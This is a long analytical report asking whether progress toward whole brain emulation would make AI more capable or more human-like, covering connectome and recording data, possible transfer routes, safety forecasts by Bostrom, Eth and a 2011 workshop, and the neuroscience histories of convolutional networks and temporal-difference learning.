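# Would Progress Toward Whole Brain Emulation Make AI More Capable or More Human-Like?

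## What brain emulation is and how it could change AI

Whole brain emulation is the attempt to copy the workings of a brain into a computer program, in enough detail that the program does what the brain would have done, and for the same reasons. The usual plan is to record a brain's activity while the animal is alive, slice and image the brain after death to map its wiring, and then build a software model that fits both sets of data. Nobody has completed this for any animal. The standard early reference is Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a roadmap that grew out of an expert workshop in Oxford. The fullest recent survey is the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, who estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

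People in the field have long expected brain emulation research to produce by-products useful for artificial intelligence. Sandberg and Bostrom thought that engineering based on partial results would help with pattern recognition and AI. The Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, suggested in May 2026 that emulation might lead to AI that is more accurate, learns more efficiently and uses less energy. Zanichelli and colleagues report that some supporters hope AI with an architecture like our own would be easier to align with human values. None of the three documents offers an experiment to support these expectations. Max Schons, who led the 2025 survey, initially shared the hope about values, but is less certain of it in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), given how fast AI is developing.

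### Emulation, simulation and brain-like AI

The word "emulation" comes from computing, where an emulator is a program that reproduces the inner workings of another machine. For Sandberg and Bostrom, a simulation mimics outward results, while an emulation also mimics the internal causes. In their formal version, the brain has a state x(t) at time t. A rule f determines the next state from the current state and the input I, so x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and a rule g determines the visible output from the state, so O(t) = g(x(t)). A model of the brain has its own state X and its own rules F and G. It simulates the brain if, starting from nearly the same state and receiving the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the brain if, in addition, F is the same rule as f, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of states.

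No model could meet a strict standard for emulation, because brains are probably chaotic and a tiny initial error would grow until the model no longer matches the brain. The roadmap therefore proposes a looser standard, under which the model's errors need only be smaller than the brain's own noise.

Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the distinction with a language model trained on one person's diary. The model could write convincing new entries, but a diary contains too little information to specify the writer's brain. Asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, the model would probably make one up, whereas an emulation of the writer would either retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

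Both definitions apply "at a chosen level of detail", and the choice matters because a model could reproduce the signals between brain regions correctly while getting every neuron wrong. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore grade models on seven scales: accuracy of wiring, share of neurons included, variety of cell types, capacity to change, detail within each neuron, chemical modulation and time resolution. They reserve "whole brain" for models with at least 90 percent of the neurons. A model that reaches their minimum on these scales counts as a candidate emulation, and how well it predicts the real brain is a separate measurement. Partial emulations, which fall below the whole-brain threshold, are working models of some parts or mechanisms of a brain.

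A digital twin is easy to confuse with an emulation. Here, the term means a network trained to predict how recorded neurons, or a recorded brain, will respond to new input. Unless its builders also copy the brain's internal causes, it is a simulation rather than an emulation. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that a Stanford initiative plans to collect data for five years to train a digital twin of the human brain, and that doubts remain about its usefulness and feasibility. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that neuroscientists are divided on whether large predictive models of this kind will help explain how brains work. That dispute may matter little to AI developers, since a recording may be useful as training data whether or not anyone understands it.

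Brain-like AI, which older texts call neuromorphic AI, uses principles from brains without copying any particular brain. Today's large language models do not fit any of these labels well except simulation, and they simulate only human behaviour. Schons compares them to aeroplanes, which fly without feathers or flapping.

### Recording, mapping and modelling

An emulation needs records of what the neurons do, a map of how they connect, and a model that combines the two. The map is called a connectome: it lists the neurons and the synapses, the junctions through which one neuron influences another. Zanichelli and colleagues describe the position in September 2025 for five species, which comes to roughly this:

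| Animal | Neurons | Recording of activity | Wiring map | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | About half the neurons, for minutes at a time | Complete, from about ten animals | 136 neurons steering a simulated body |
| Zebrafish larva | About 100,000 | Over 70,000 neurons, about once a second | Whole brain imaged, tracing not fully corrected | Single circuits, and networks that predict activity |
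| Fruit fly (adult) | About 140,000 in the brain | Whole brain, without separating every cell | Complete | Whole brain, with very simple neurons |
| Mouse | About 70 million | Up to a million neurons near the brain's surface, twice a second | One cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain | About 230,000 neurons of visual cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | About 100 neurons at once from one probe, during surgery | One cubic millimetre, mostly uncorrected | All 86 billion in simplified form, with wiring estimated from brain scans |

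In September 2026 an international team presented the connectome, or wiring map, of an adult male fly's brain and nerve cord together, with 166,700 neurons, according to WebWire's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience* (2026). Schons expected a zebrafish map to be finished in 2026, made from the same animal in which the activity of 70,000 neurons had been recorded. Such matched data are rare, and they are valuable because a modeller can check the wiring against the activity it produced.

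Mapping a brain is easier to scale up than recording its activity. Mapping uses dead tissue, which keeps still, so a laboratory with enough microscopes and money can image as much of it as it likes. Correcting the tracing by hand was long the worst bottleneck, but AI is removing it. Schons credits one Google tool with cutting that labour about eightyfold. (At present, AI mostly helps brain research rather than the reverse.) Recording requires a living brain, and in mice, scattered light limits single-cell imaging to the outer millimetre or so. Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that for mice and humans, modellers will have to infer much of what neurons do from their structure and chemistry.

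We don't yet know whether that inference can work. One encouraging experiment in mouse cortex found that the size of a synapse reliably predicts its strength. But researchers who stimulated neurons in the worm and tracked the signals across 23,433 pairs of cells found that the signals often differed from what the wiring predicted, because neurons also influence each other through chemicals released outside synapses. Both results are in the 2025 survey. The worm result is more worrying because researchers have had a map of the worm's wiring since 1986.

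The modelling step turns all this into equations. A popular choice is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. Incoming signals raise its voltage, which leaks away over time. If the voltage crosses a threshold, the neuron fires a brief pulse, or spike, and resets. Even simple model neurons have values that someone must set, such as the speed of the leak and the strength of each synapse. Different settings can produce the same activity, so a model may match a recording even when its settings are wrong. Experiments that switch particular neurons on or off help to rule out incorrect models. A short companion to the survey, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), names the shortage of good experimental data as the main barrier, ahead of hardware and algorithms.

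Schons guesses that an accurate emulation of an animal with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fly or a larval fish, could arrive in three to eight years. A convincing mouse emulation might follow in the 2030s and a first human one by the late 2040s, though Schons says the human one could take 20 to 50 years longer. Any near-term gains for AI from emulation will therefore come from work on small animals or from unfinished work on large ones.

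### Why most models do not learn

Plasticity refers to the changes in synapses and neurons by which a brain learns and remembers. Schons lists it among the components that any emulation must have, and adds that no existing model has all of them. Large models usually hold their synapses fixed. *CerebroSim* (2026), which describes a human-scale simulation on a supercomputer, explains that this is because the biological evidence is too weak to set the values of plasticity rules reliably across a whole brain.

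The weakness comes from how laboratories gather the evidence. A wiring map shows the synapses as they were when the animal died, but it doesn't directly show the rule that changes them. Recordings follow a living brain, but even the longest cover at most a hundredth of the animal's life. Lasting changes in a synapse take hours or days and involve chains of molecular events that are hard to observe in living tissue. Zanichelli and colleagues found no substantial dataset on plasticity in larval zebrafish. In mice, experience shapes the wiring, so modelling memory would require mapping several animals, which the researchers call prohibitively expensive even for small volumes.

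The best-known candidate rule is spike-timing-dependent plasticity, in which a synapse grows stronger when the sending neuron fires tens of milliseconds before the receiving one, and weaker when the order is reversed. Simple versions fail to capture what happens when neurons fire in bursts or at different rates. More elaborate versions track calcium flowing into the cell, which adds more unknown values. Adult brains also grow new connections and remove old ones. *Rewiring of adult neural networks* (2026) argues that this rewiring appears to occur throughout the brain, and that modellers need to understand the process in detail before they can tell which parts to leave out.

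This is arguably the most important gap for AI. A model with fixed synapses can show how an experienced brain responds to the world, but not how it learned to respond that way. Efficient learning, one of the main benefits that the Allen Institute and others hope to pass on to AI, depends on the synaptic changes that these models omit.

### Routes from brain research to AI

Sandberg and Bostrom assumed that emulating a brain requires little understanding of the brain as a whole, only a database of low-level facts and the local rules that carry the brain from one moment to the next. If they are right, a team could finish an emulation without knowing why it is intelligent, in which case AI engineers would learn no new principle from it. Conversely, one well-understood mechanism could be useful to engineers decades before anyone emulates the brain it came from.

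So it is better to ask about particular routes of transfer, meaning ways a finding, dataset or tool from brain research enters the design or training of an AI system. There are at least six such routes.

Brain emulation could change AI most directly through learning rules. Most AI networks learn by calculating an overall error and passing corrections back through every layer. An engineer could replace this with spike-timing-dependent plasticity, in which each connection changes based only on the activity of the two units it joins.

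A second route is to give a network the pattern of connections measured in a real brain and then train it on a task, as *Functional Whole-Brain Models* (2026) describes. The clearest example is in *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026), which uses the fly's connectome as the architecture of a controller for a simulated fly body.

Recordings of brain activity can serve as training data. Suppose a laboratory shows 10,000 photographs to a mouse and records activity in its visual cortex. Without using any data on how the mouse's brain is wired, a developer could then train an image classifier both to name the object in each photograph and to produce internal activity that resembles the mouse's.

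Reward circuits are the parts of the brain that make some outcomes attractive and others unpleasant. The hormone oxytocin, for instance, influences the bond between mothers and newborns. If researchers learned which sights and sounds trigger such a circuit and what it then reinforces, developers could write a similar rule into the reward an AI agent receives during training.

Partial emulations could also become AI systems themselves after further training. For example, engineers could connect a model of a patch of visual cortex to a car's camera and adjust the model's synapses until it recognises pedestrians. Newer brain-modelling software makes this easier because, like AI training software, it can compute how a small change in each of the model's parameters would alter the result. But nothing in this training keeps the model faithful to the biology, so the trained network may no longer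 be an emulation.

The last route is hardware. Neuromorphic chips have circuits that imitate neurons communicating by spikes, and many have room for only a limited number of synapses. *Rewiring of adult neural networks* suggests running machine-learning models on such chips by growing and pruning connections, as the brain does. For example, a chip might drop a connection that carries few signals and reuse the space for a more useful one.

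Some routes need much more emulation than others. Matching a classifier to mouse recordings needs none, and a learning rule could come from a few cells in a dish. Only the wiring and further training routes use the field's distinctive products, the complete map and the working model.

### What "more advanced" and "more human-like" mean

In this report, one AI system is more advanced than another if it gets a better result from the same data, computing or energy, or the same result from less. If two classifiers both recognise 90 percent of test images but one needed a tenth as many labelled examples, that one is more advanced in its use of data. It might still use more electricity, so the resource should be specified in any claim of progress.

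"More human-like" is harder to define, because people use it for at least three properties. The first is behaviour, meaning that the system does what a person would do, mistakes included. The second is internal representation, meaning that the system's internal activity groups and separates things as a human brain does. Researchers often estimate this with a brain alignment score, which measures how well a model's internal activity predicts recorded brain activity. The third is motives, meaning what the system works to bring about, including in situations its training did not cover.

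An AI can be human-like in one of these ways without being human-like in the others. Suppose a company builds a chess program for beginners to play against, and trains it on millions of amateur games to predict the next move. The program behaves like a human, blundering where amateurs blunder. Its internal representation of the board may not resemble any player's, and it has nothing like a wish to win, because its training rewarded only correct prediction. The company then scans amateurs' brains while they study positions, and retrains the program until its internal activity predicts the scans. This raises its alignment score but doesn't change its moves. Finally, the company trains a new program from scratch, rewarding it for novelty and for keeping its opponent entertained. This program has something closer to human motives, but it may well play moves that no human would consider.

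None of the three programs has to be good at chess. The first is weak by design because it copies human mistakes, which lose games. Progress towards human-likeness and progress in capability are separate, and an experiment that measures one is weak evidence about the other.

Most of the detailed brain data come from worms, flies, fish and mice. An AI system that borrows from a fly's brain may be brain-like without being human-like in any of the three senses.

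### Testing a claim of transfer

Any claim that brain research has improved AI, or will, can be put to four questions:

1. What passed from brain research to AI?
2. Did it beat a fair control?
3. Did it make the AI more capable or more human-like?
4. Would engineers have found it without the brain?

To show what AI took from brain research, one has to identify a particular finding, dataset or tool. Shared vocabulary is not enough, because the term "neural network" is used for AI systems that borrow little from biology. It also matters whether that item came from emulation research or from neuroscience that would have happened anyway.

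A fair control has the same advantages as the system being tested, except for the biological ingredient. For wiring, the usual control is a shuffled network, which has the same size and overall statistics but scrambled connections. The result can depend on what the control holds constant. *Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system* (2026) compared the fly's real wiring with several scrambled versions on visual tasks. The real wiring did better than versions that kept both its total length of wire and its mix of short and long connections, but worse than versions free to break either limit. A biologist can fairly read this as evidence that evolution found an efficient design for a small head. The versions without the limits are the relevant comparison for an AI engineer, who does not have to fit the network into that space.

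Judging whether an AI has become more capable or more human-like requires specifying a measure, and the AI may have become neither. A network that predicts the activity of mouse neurons very well may be valuable to neuroscience without making AI more capable or more human-like.

The hardest question to settle is whether engineers would have found the same thing without studying the brain, since nobody can rerun history without the biology. One clue is whether other people reached the same design from mathematics alone, or at about the same time. Another is whether later versions dropped the biological details and worked just as well, which would suggest that the brain gave engineers a hint and they worked out the rest. Timing also matters, because a finding that engineers would otherwise have missed for twenty years is a much better reason to pay for a connectome than one they would have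 reached a year later.

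## The 2011 forecast that brain-like AI would arrive before emulation

In 2011 the Singularity Institute, a Californian nonprofit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, held a two-day workshop after its annual conference, the Singularity Summit. The participants discussed whether humanity should speed up the technologies that whole brain emulation needs. They were mainly interested in safety, and wanted to know whether the arrival of superintelligence would go better if emulated humans existed first. A superintelligence is a machine that greatly outperforms people at almost everything.

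They concluded that humanity should not accelerate emulation. Timing was the tiebreaker, because work on emulation would, if anything, bring superintelligence sooner, and they thought an earlier arrival made a good outcome less likely. The institute accepted that the same reasoning applied to AI built from scratch. The workshop's report described the conclusion as a current best guess and noted many shortcomings in how the organisers had gathered opinions.

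By one account, everyone at the discussions wished that emulated humans could come before other AI. But they feared that the neuroscience needed for emulation would enable brain-like AI first, and that such an AI would lack a human upbringing and human emotions. They also put the chance of a good outcome at only about 14 percent if AI built from scratch came first.

Whether extra funding for emulation does harm depends on how much it also helps brain-like AI and on how safe each kind of AI is. Let S, B and E be the chances of a good outcome if the first superhuman AI is built from scratch, brain-like, or an emulation. Suppose the funding raises the chance of emulation coming first by e and the chance of brain-like AI coming first by b, both at the expense of AI built from scratch. Ignoring timing, the overall chance of a good outcome changes by e(E − S) − b(S − B). If S is 14 percent and,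 purely for illustration, E is 30 percent and B is 5 percent, the funding does harm only if b is more than about 1.8 times e. If brain-like AI is no more dangerous than AI built from scratch, the spillover does no harm except by making superhuman AI arrive sooner.

### Why understanding might come before copying

The argument that brain-like AI would come first has four steps:

1. To emulate a brain, researchers need working models of its parts.
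2. Building and testing those models reveals some of the principles by which the parts learn and compute.
3. Using a principle is easier than copying a whole brain, because an engineer can ignore most of the biological detail.
4. Somebody therefore builds brain-like AI before anyone finishes an emulation.

AISafety.info's *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?* uses an analogy set in 1900, before the first powered flights. An inventor trying to build a mechanical bird would have learned about aerodynamics, and could have used that knowledge to build a fixed-wing aeroplane, which is much simpler.

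Nick Bostrom, who had co-written the 2008 roadmap for emulation, made a similar forecast in The Conversation in 2014. Programmers already knew that the brain is a neural network, learns from reward and processes perceptions in a hierarchy. Bostrom thought a few more such principles might be enough for somebody to "clobber together" a brain-like AI. The first emulations would probably be crude, with distorted, only roughly human minds. Bostrom expected emulation research to "spill over into neuromorphic AI" before it produced even these crude emulations.

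The second step is the most doubtful. One early reader of the workshop's report objected that going from a model neuron to brain-like AI should be about as hard as going from a transistor to ordinary AI. Engineers understand transistors very well, but they can't learn how to write a chess program from that knowledge. Another reader replied that evolution has already shaped neurons for producing intelligence, and that the brain is a working example of how to put them together. Researchers could also simulate some simpler brain systems well before a whole brain.

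The reply gives a reason to expect useful partial models, but a partial model can work without anyone knowing why. *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* (Wiley, 2019) describes a later workshop where Randal Koene, founder of the emulation charity Carboncopies, and Anders Sandberg, the roadmap's other author, discussed the same problem. They concluded that emulation research might not help AI very much, because it could succeed by reproducing the low-level workings of neurons without uncovering the brain's algorithms.

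This distinction between facts and algorithms seems weakest for plasticity, because a rule for how a synapse changes is both a low-level fact and part of a learning algorithm. If emulation research does spill over into AI, learning rules are a likely route, though researchers who build models with fixed synapses have not had to find those rules.

The forecast also depends on which technology arrives last. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, generated 100,000 random scenarios for the first human emulation. Each scenario drew dates for sufficient computing power, good enough scanning and enough neuroscience to turn a scan into a running model, and emulation arrived on the latest of the three. Among the scenarios in which emulation arrived at all, 50 percent had it before 2064 and 2.4 percent before 2040. Computing power came last in 56 percent of scenarios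 and neuroscience in 35 percent.

If computing power is the last requirement to be met, researchers may have good models of brain parts for years before they can run a whole human brain, which gives AI developers plenty of time to borrow from those models. If neuroscience is last, the scanners and computers will already exist, and an emulation could follow soon after the final piece of understanding, so the gap in which to build brain-like AI might be short. Sandberg warned that the inputs were largely personal guesses. The shortage of experimental data is now a bigger obstacle than hardware, which makes a short gap somewhat more plausible than it looked in 2014.

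### Why Bostrom thought brain-like AI the least safe kind

Bostrom wanted the developers of the first human-level AI to understand it deeply, ideally well enough to prove theorems about how it would behave as it became more intelligent. Working from mathematical first principles would push them towards that understanding, whereas they could succeed without it by borrowing from the brain. In The Conversation, Bostrom raised the same objection to brute-force methods, such as using huge amounts of computing to evolve an AI.

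Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, sets out the fuller ranking from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). The comparison covers three ways of reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Eth defines as AI at least as smart as humans in most or all respects. Programmers could devise it from scratch, they could borrow key features of the brain's architecture, or they could emulate a particular person. Brain-like AI ranks last because it combines the disadvantages of the other two. It is messier than AI built from scratch, so it would be harder to give it chosen values. But unlike an emulation, it would not come with compassion and other human values already in place. (Steven Byrnes's later proposal to map the brain's reward circuits is an attempt to supply some of what is missing.)

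Eth draws this as a J-shaped curve, plotting expected safety against similarity to the human brain. Safety at first falls as AI becomes more brain-like, because the design gets messier. It then rises steeply as the AI nears a complete copy, because the copy contains human values. The curve illustrates these two arguments and is not based on measurements. If human values depended on a few circuits that engineers could copy separately, the rise would begin much earlier.

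Eth and Bostrom disagree about whether emulation or AI built from scratch should come first. Bostrom leaned towards AI built from scratch because it would eventually be the most powerful kind. Humanity would have to face its arrival anyway, and developing emulations beforehand would add another dangerous transition. Eth replies that the extra transition would be fairly mild and make the later one safer. An emulated person would start out with roughly human abilities, and none of the seven billion people then alive had taken over the world. Psychologists could screen emulations for antisocial tendencies. Well-chosen emulated researchers, thinking much faster than biological ones, could then work on making the more powerful AI safe. Eth admits that a competitive economy might favour profitable emulations over ethical ones and tempt firms to neglect safeguards.

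Much of Eth's case rests on the claim that brains tolerate small errors, so a slightly faulty emulation would still be safe. A 2026 memo, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, gives reasons to doubt that this holds for learning. Antidepressants alter how people process emotion, some sedatives impair memory formation, and changing a single amino acid in one enzyme measurably affects how people think. An emulation with slightly wrong plasticity rules might therefore resemble the original person after years on a drug, recognisable but with a changed personality. This is a serious problem for Eth's argument, because the reason for trusting an emulation was that it would keep the original person's motives.

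Eth agreed with the 2011 workshop that a general push for emulation could produce brain-like AI first, so he looked for technologies that would help emulation more than brain-like AI. Emulation needs greater knowledge of details, while brain-like AI needs greater conceptual understanding. Eth therefore recommended nanoscale probes that could record what happens inside synapses in a living brain, arguing that emulation was unlikely to succeed without them. But Eth also wrote that the probes would help neuroscientists work out how neural circuits are built and what they do, which a designer of brain-like AI would want to know. The recommendation holds only if the probes help emulation more than brain-like AI, which would be very hard to estimate in advance.

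### The case that emulation would make AI safer

Anna Salamon presented a more hopeful view, developed with Carl Shulman, in a talk for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI* treats emulation as a temporary stage, because emulated researchers could design AGI faster than biological ones. A project that reached emulation four years ahead of its rivals and could run its researchers at a thousand times human speed would have 4,000 subjective years to design safety measures. The emulated researchers would also speed up whenever computers did, making it easier for them to keep track of their AI experiments.

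Some of these advantages are dangerous if misused. A project could test an emulated worker, reset the worker to a saved state and test again until the behaviour was predictable. Salamon points out that a totalitarian government could use the same method to keep people's goals from changing.

The thousandfold speed-up now looks optimistic. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that a human emulation would run at up to about five times human speed and cost between $20,000 and $80,000 an hour. At that speed, a four-year lead gives the researchers 20 years of subjective time. Cheaper computing would reduce the cost of both emulations and competing AI.

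Salamon was least certain whether anyone could make emulation come first. Emulation needs computing hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience, and progress in all three also speeds up brain-like AI. Salamon and Shulman agreed with the workshop on this point. They thought emulation was still worth investigating because the safety benefits might outweigh this spillover.

In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) focus on the order in which technologies arrive. They think emulation would be safer if it came sooner, because slower processors would make its effects on society more gradual. The workshop had treated an early arrival as a disadvantage, but both views could be right, because the workshop was considering superintelligence in general and Eckersley and Sandberg were considering the disruption caused by emulations themselves.

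They also suggest, more tentatively, that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because more emulations would then exist at the start. Scanning first would also address part of the workshop's worry, since AI developers would have fewer principles to borrow. But if the computers running emulations can be kept secure, they favour developing the technology through open science and open-source software. That would make every useful finding available to AI developers as soon as it appeared.

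### How the forecast has fared

Highly capable AI arrived before emulation or anything built from emulation research. Companies used enormous amounts of computing power to train large neural networks on human writing, and these networks now outperform people at many kinds of intellectual work. Saad (2025) describes progress towards detailed emulation of the human brain as modest by comparison, and thinks it may not be feasible for decades.

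Mainstream AI researchers seem to have judged emulation's role in this better than enthusiasts did. A survey by Bostrom and Vincent Müller, summarised in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, let respondents choose several research approaches that might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence. No respondents from a list of the 100 most cited AI authors chose whole brain emulation, but 46 percent of those who had attended AGI conferences did.

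This history shows that very capable AI did not have to wait for discoveries made by modelling the brain in detail. It also weakens the workshop's argument about timing, because AI is now so far ahead of emulation that a finding from emulation research has much less opportunity to bring superintelligence forward.

The narrower forecast, that a serious attempt at emulation would produce brain-like AI before it produced an emulation, remains untested because the field is still tiny and no one has made the kind of push that the workshop advised against. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* makes a new version of the argument, about partial emulations. Better models of fly, fish and mouse brains could provide a first test. If the models are accurate and AI engineers still find nothing in them to use, the second step of the argument will look wrong.

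The forecast has already come true if "brain-like" is defined generously enough to include today's AI. Bostrom counted neural networks and learning from reward among the principles already taken from the brain, and *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) goes further, arguing that neuroscience informed most of the major architectural ideas in AI's history. This would not support the workshop's reasoning, which required the useful ideas to come from work towards emulation, but they came from other research, much of it done before emulation was an organised field.

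Bostrom ranked AI built from scratch as safer than brain-like AI because its designers would have to understand it, but this reason doesn't hold for language models. Developers train these models by automatically adjusting billions of numbers, and they cannot fully explain how a finished model reaches its answers, so it has the messiness that Bostrom feared in brain-like AI. This doesn't make brain-like AI safe, but it narrows the difference between S and B in the calculation above, so a spillover from emulation research would do less harm than the workshop's participants had reason to expect.

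Fast progress in AI has since led some people to favor the opposite policy. Foresight Institute's *Foresight Neurotech Workshop 2023* (2023) describes a renewed interest in speeding up emulation, so that software minds with human values would exist in time to reduce the danger from other AI. The plan would work only if AI arrives slowly enough, a concerted effort can speed up emulation, and that effort creates no serious new risks or ethical problems. The first condition looks particularly hard to meet. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* puts AGI probably five to ten years away, well before the date Schons gives for a first human emulation.

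## Image-recognition networks and reward learning: what AI took from earlier neuroscience

Bostrom thought AI had already taken principles from the brain, and the histories of two of them, hierarchical perception and learning from reward, are detailed enough to check that claim. Engineers built hierarchical perception into convolutional networks, which came to dominate image recognition. Learning from reward corresponds to temporal-difference learning, in which a program learns to predict rewards. Neither came from emulation research, but both help show how much biological detail engineers keep when they borrow from the brain, and whether they needed the brain at all.

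### From cat neurons to convolutional networks

Around 1960, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single neurons in the visual cortex of anaesthetised cats while shining patterns of light onto a screen. Their 1962 paper, *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex*, described 303 neurons and classified 233 as "simple". Each simple cell responds to a small patch of the visual field, called its receptive field. Light excites the cell in some parts of the patch and inhibits it in others. Straight lines separate these parts, so the cell fires most strongly to a bar or edge at one angle. Tilting the bar by more than 5 to 10 degrees usually weakened the response greatly.

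The other 70 cells were "complex". A typical one also responded to a bar at a particular angle, but the bar's exact position within the receptive field mattered much less. In Hubel and Wiesel's model of the visual cortex, simple cells feed complex cells, which feed further layers that respond to more complicated features over larger areas.

In *Neocognitron* (1980), Kunihiko Fukushima turned this hierarchy into an artificial network that alternates layers of "S-cells" and "C-cells". S-cells, modelled on simple cells, each detect one feature at one position. C-cells, modelled on complex cells, respond if any of several neighbouring S-cells detects its feature, so a small shift in the image has little effect on them. After several pairs of these layers, the last layer responds to a whole shape wherever it appears.

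The design works only if the S-cells for a given feature have identical synapses at every position. Fukushima ensured this with a rule that whenever one cell in a group strengthened its synapses, every other cell in the group made the same change. He admitted that nobody knew whether real synapses behave this way, or how they could.

Le Cun, Boser and colleagues (1989), in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, used a similar arrangement to read zip codes from the US mail. They likened it to the neocognitron but trained it by backpropagation, which passes error corrections back through every layer. They gave many units the same weights (the numbers that set the strength of each connection) for engineering reasons. A detector useful in one part of an image is probably useful in other parts too. Sharing weights also leaves fewer numbers to learn, which makes the network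 more likely to read new digits correctly. The network had 98,442 connections but only 2,578 independent parameters, and it misread 3.4 percent of the test digits.

### Why neurons cannot share weights

Weight sharing is easiest to see in one dimension. Let x_j be the activity of input j and z_i the activity of output unit i. In an ordinary network, z_i = Σ_j w_ij x_j, with a separate weight w_ij for every pair of units. In a convolutional network, z_i = Σ_j w_(i−j) x_j, so the weight between two units depends only on their relative position. A convolutional network that learns to detect a vertical edge at one position can therefore detect one at any position.

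A computer can do this because thousands of connections can use the same stored number. In a brain, each synapse is a separate physical structure that changes with the activity and chemistry around it. Keeping two distant synapses identical would require copying every change from one to the other, and neuroscientists know of no mechanism that does this.

In *Towards Biologically Plausible Convolutional Networks*, Pogodin, Lillicrap and colleagues (2021) compared a convolutional network, which shares the same weights across an image, with a network that had the same pattern of connections but could change every weight independently. On CIFAR10, a test in which networks sort small photographs into ten classes, accuracy was 88.3 percent with sharing and 80.9 percent without it. On a harder test with 200 classes, accuracy was 38.6 percent with sharing and 29.6 percent without it. Showing the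 second network 16 shifted copies of each CIFAR10 image, a little like the shifts that eye movements produce, raised its accuracy only to 85.0 percent.

The same researchers found a way for neurons to approximate sharing. The network occasionally pauses for a sleep-like phase, in which sideways connections give groups of neurons the same input and a local learning rule pulls each neuron's weights towards its group's average. Accuracy on CIFAR10 recovered to 87.4 percent with a pause after every batch of training images, and was 82.0 percent with a pause every hundred batches. To save time, the researchers tested the neural mechanism only in a small simulation, and set the weights directly to the average in the image tests. The results suggest that brains might be able to do something like weight sharing, but they are not evidence that brains do.

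Samuel Gershman, a Harvard neuroscientist, argued in 2024 that convolutional networks contradicted the biology from the start. Hubel and Wiesel reported in 1959 that simple cells vary in shape and their receptive fields range from 4 to 10 degrees across. Many cells also favoured one eye or responded to movement. Fukushima left all this out and made the cells in each group shifted copies of one another. Gershman considered this unrealistic assumption very important in practice because it allowed engineers to share weights.

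Local connections, the realistic part of the design, mattered too. One group of units in Le Cun's network has 576 units looking at a 28-by-28 grid. If every unit had its own connection to every point on the grid, the group would need about 452,000 weights. Limiting each unit to a 5-by-5 patch, much as a neuron has a limited receptive field, cuts this to about 15,000, and sharing the same weights across all the units then cuts it to 26. *Learning in the Machine* (2019) says that, in general, local connections reduce the number of weights at least as much as sharing does. In this group, local connections remove more weights, but sharing cuts the number by a larger proportion.

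Engineers would probably have found convolutional networks without the studies of cat vision, but some years later. They already had a separate source for weight sharing, since Le Cun and colleagues noted that it had appeared in a 1986 paper on backpropagation. The value of detecting local features and combining them also follows from the geometry of images. But Fukushima had a working version almost a decade before the zip code reader, and he openly based its structure on physiology.

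Later designs support this reading. Vision transformers, a newer kind of image network, cut an image into patches and apply the same weights to each patch. As Pogodin and colleagues point out, these networks still need weight sharing, which neurons cannot do. They do without the alternating layers of simple and complex cells, which made up much of what earlier networks took from research on cats' vision.

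### Temporal-difference learning and dopamine

Suppose a program is in some state s, such as a square in a maze, and V(s) is its estimate of the total reward it will collect from there onwards. It makes one move, receives a reward r and arrives in a new state s′, which has its own estimate V(s′). Temporal-difference learning computes an error:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If the error δ is positive, the move turned out better than the program predicted. The program then corrects its old estimate by a small fraction α of the error, so V(s) becomes V(s) + αδ.

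For example, suppose V(s) is 4, and the move earns a reward of 1 and leads to a square with an estimate of 5. With γ at 0.9, the error is 1 + 0.9 × 5 − 4 = 1.5. With α at 0.1, the program raises its estimate for the first square from 4 to 4.15 after that single move, before it reaches the end of the maze.

Richard Sutton published the algorithm in 1988. In 1997, Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague showed that dopamine-releasing neurons in monkeys' brains behave much as if they were signalling the error, δ. Suppose a drop of juice is worth 1 and there is no discounting. When the juice was a surprise, the error was 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, and the neurons fired a burst. Once the monkey had learned that a light predicted the juice, the error when the juice arrived was 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, and the neurons no longer reacted to it. They fired at the light instead, which was now the first sign that juice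 was coming. If the light came on but no juice followed, the error was 0 + 0 − 1 = −1, and the neurons' firing briefly fell below its normal rate.

The algorithm predates the finding by nine years, so the finding can't have inspired it. Animal learning is a more likely inspiration. Sutton and his collaborator Andrew Barto were trying to explain classical conditioning, the kind of learning that made Pavlov's dogs salivate at a signal for food. They also knew of work on the biology of simple learning. *Integrating Model Development Across Computational Neuroscience, Cognitive Science and Machine Learning* credits neuroscience and psychology with laying the foundations for breakthroughs in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from reward.

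Gershman thinks this inspiration was weak. Sutton and Barto wrote about conditioning in 1981 and 1990, using largely the same evidence from animals, but only the later work contains the temporal-difference algorithm. If the animal data had been enough to suggest it, they could have found it in 1981. In between, they had worked out the structure of the problem a learning machine has to solve. *Counterfactual Reasoning as the Missing Link Between Statistical AI and Human Cognition* likewise traces reinforcement learning to control theory and dynamic programming, a mathematical method for planning a sequence of decisions, and treats the match with dopamine as a later convergence.

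Gershman's comparison shows that the animal data were not sufficient, but they may still have been necessary. Sutton and Barto might not have chosen this problem without an interest in how animals learn. But they drew mostly on animal behaviour, which psychologists can study without examining the brain. Even if their work counts as a success for the study of natural intelligence, it is a poor precedent for mapping and modelling brains.

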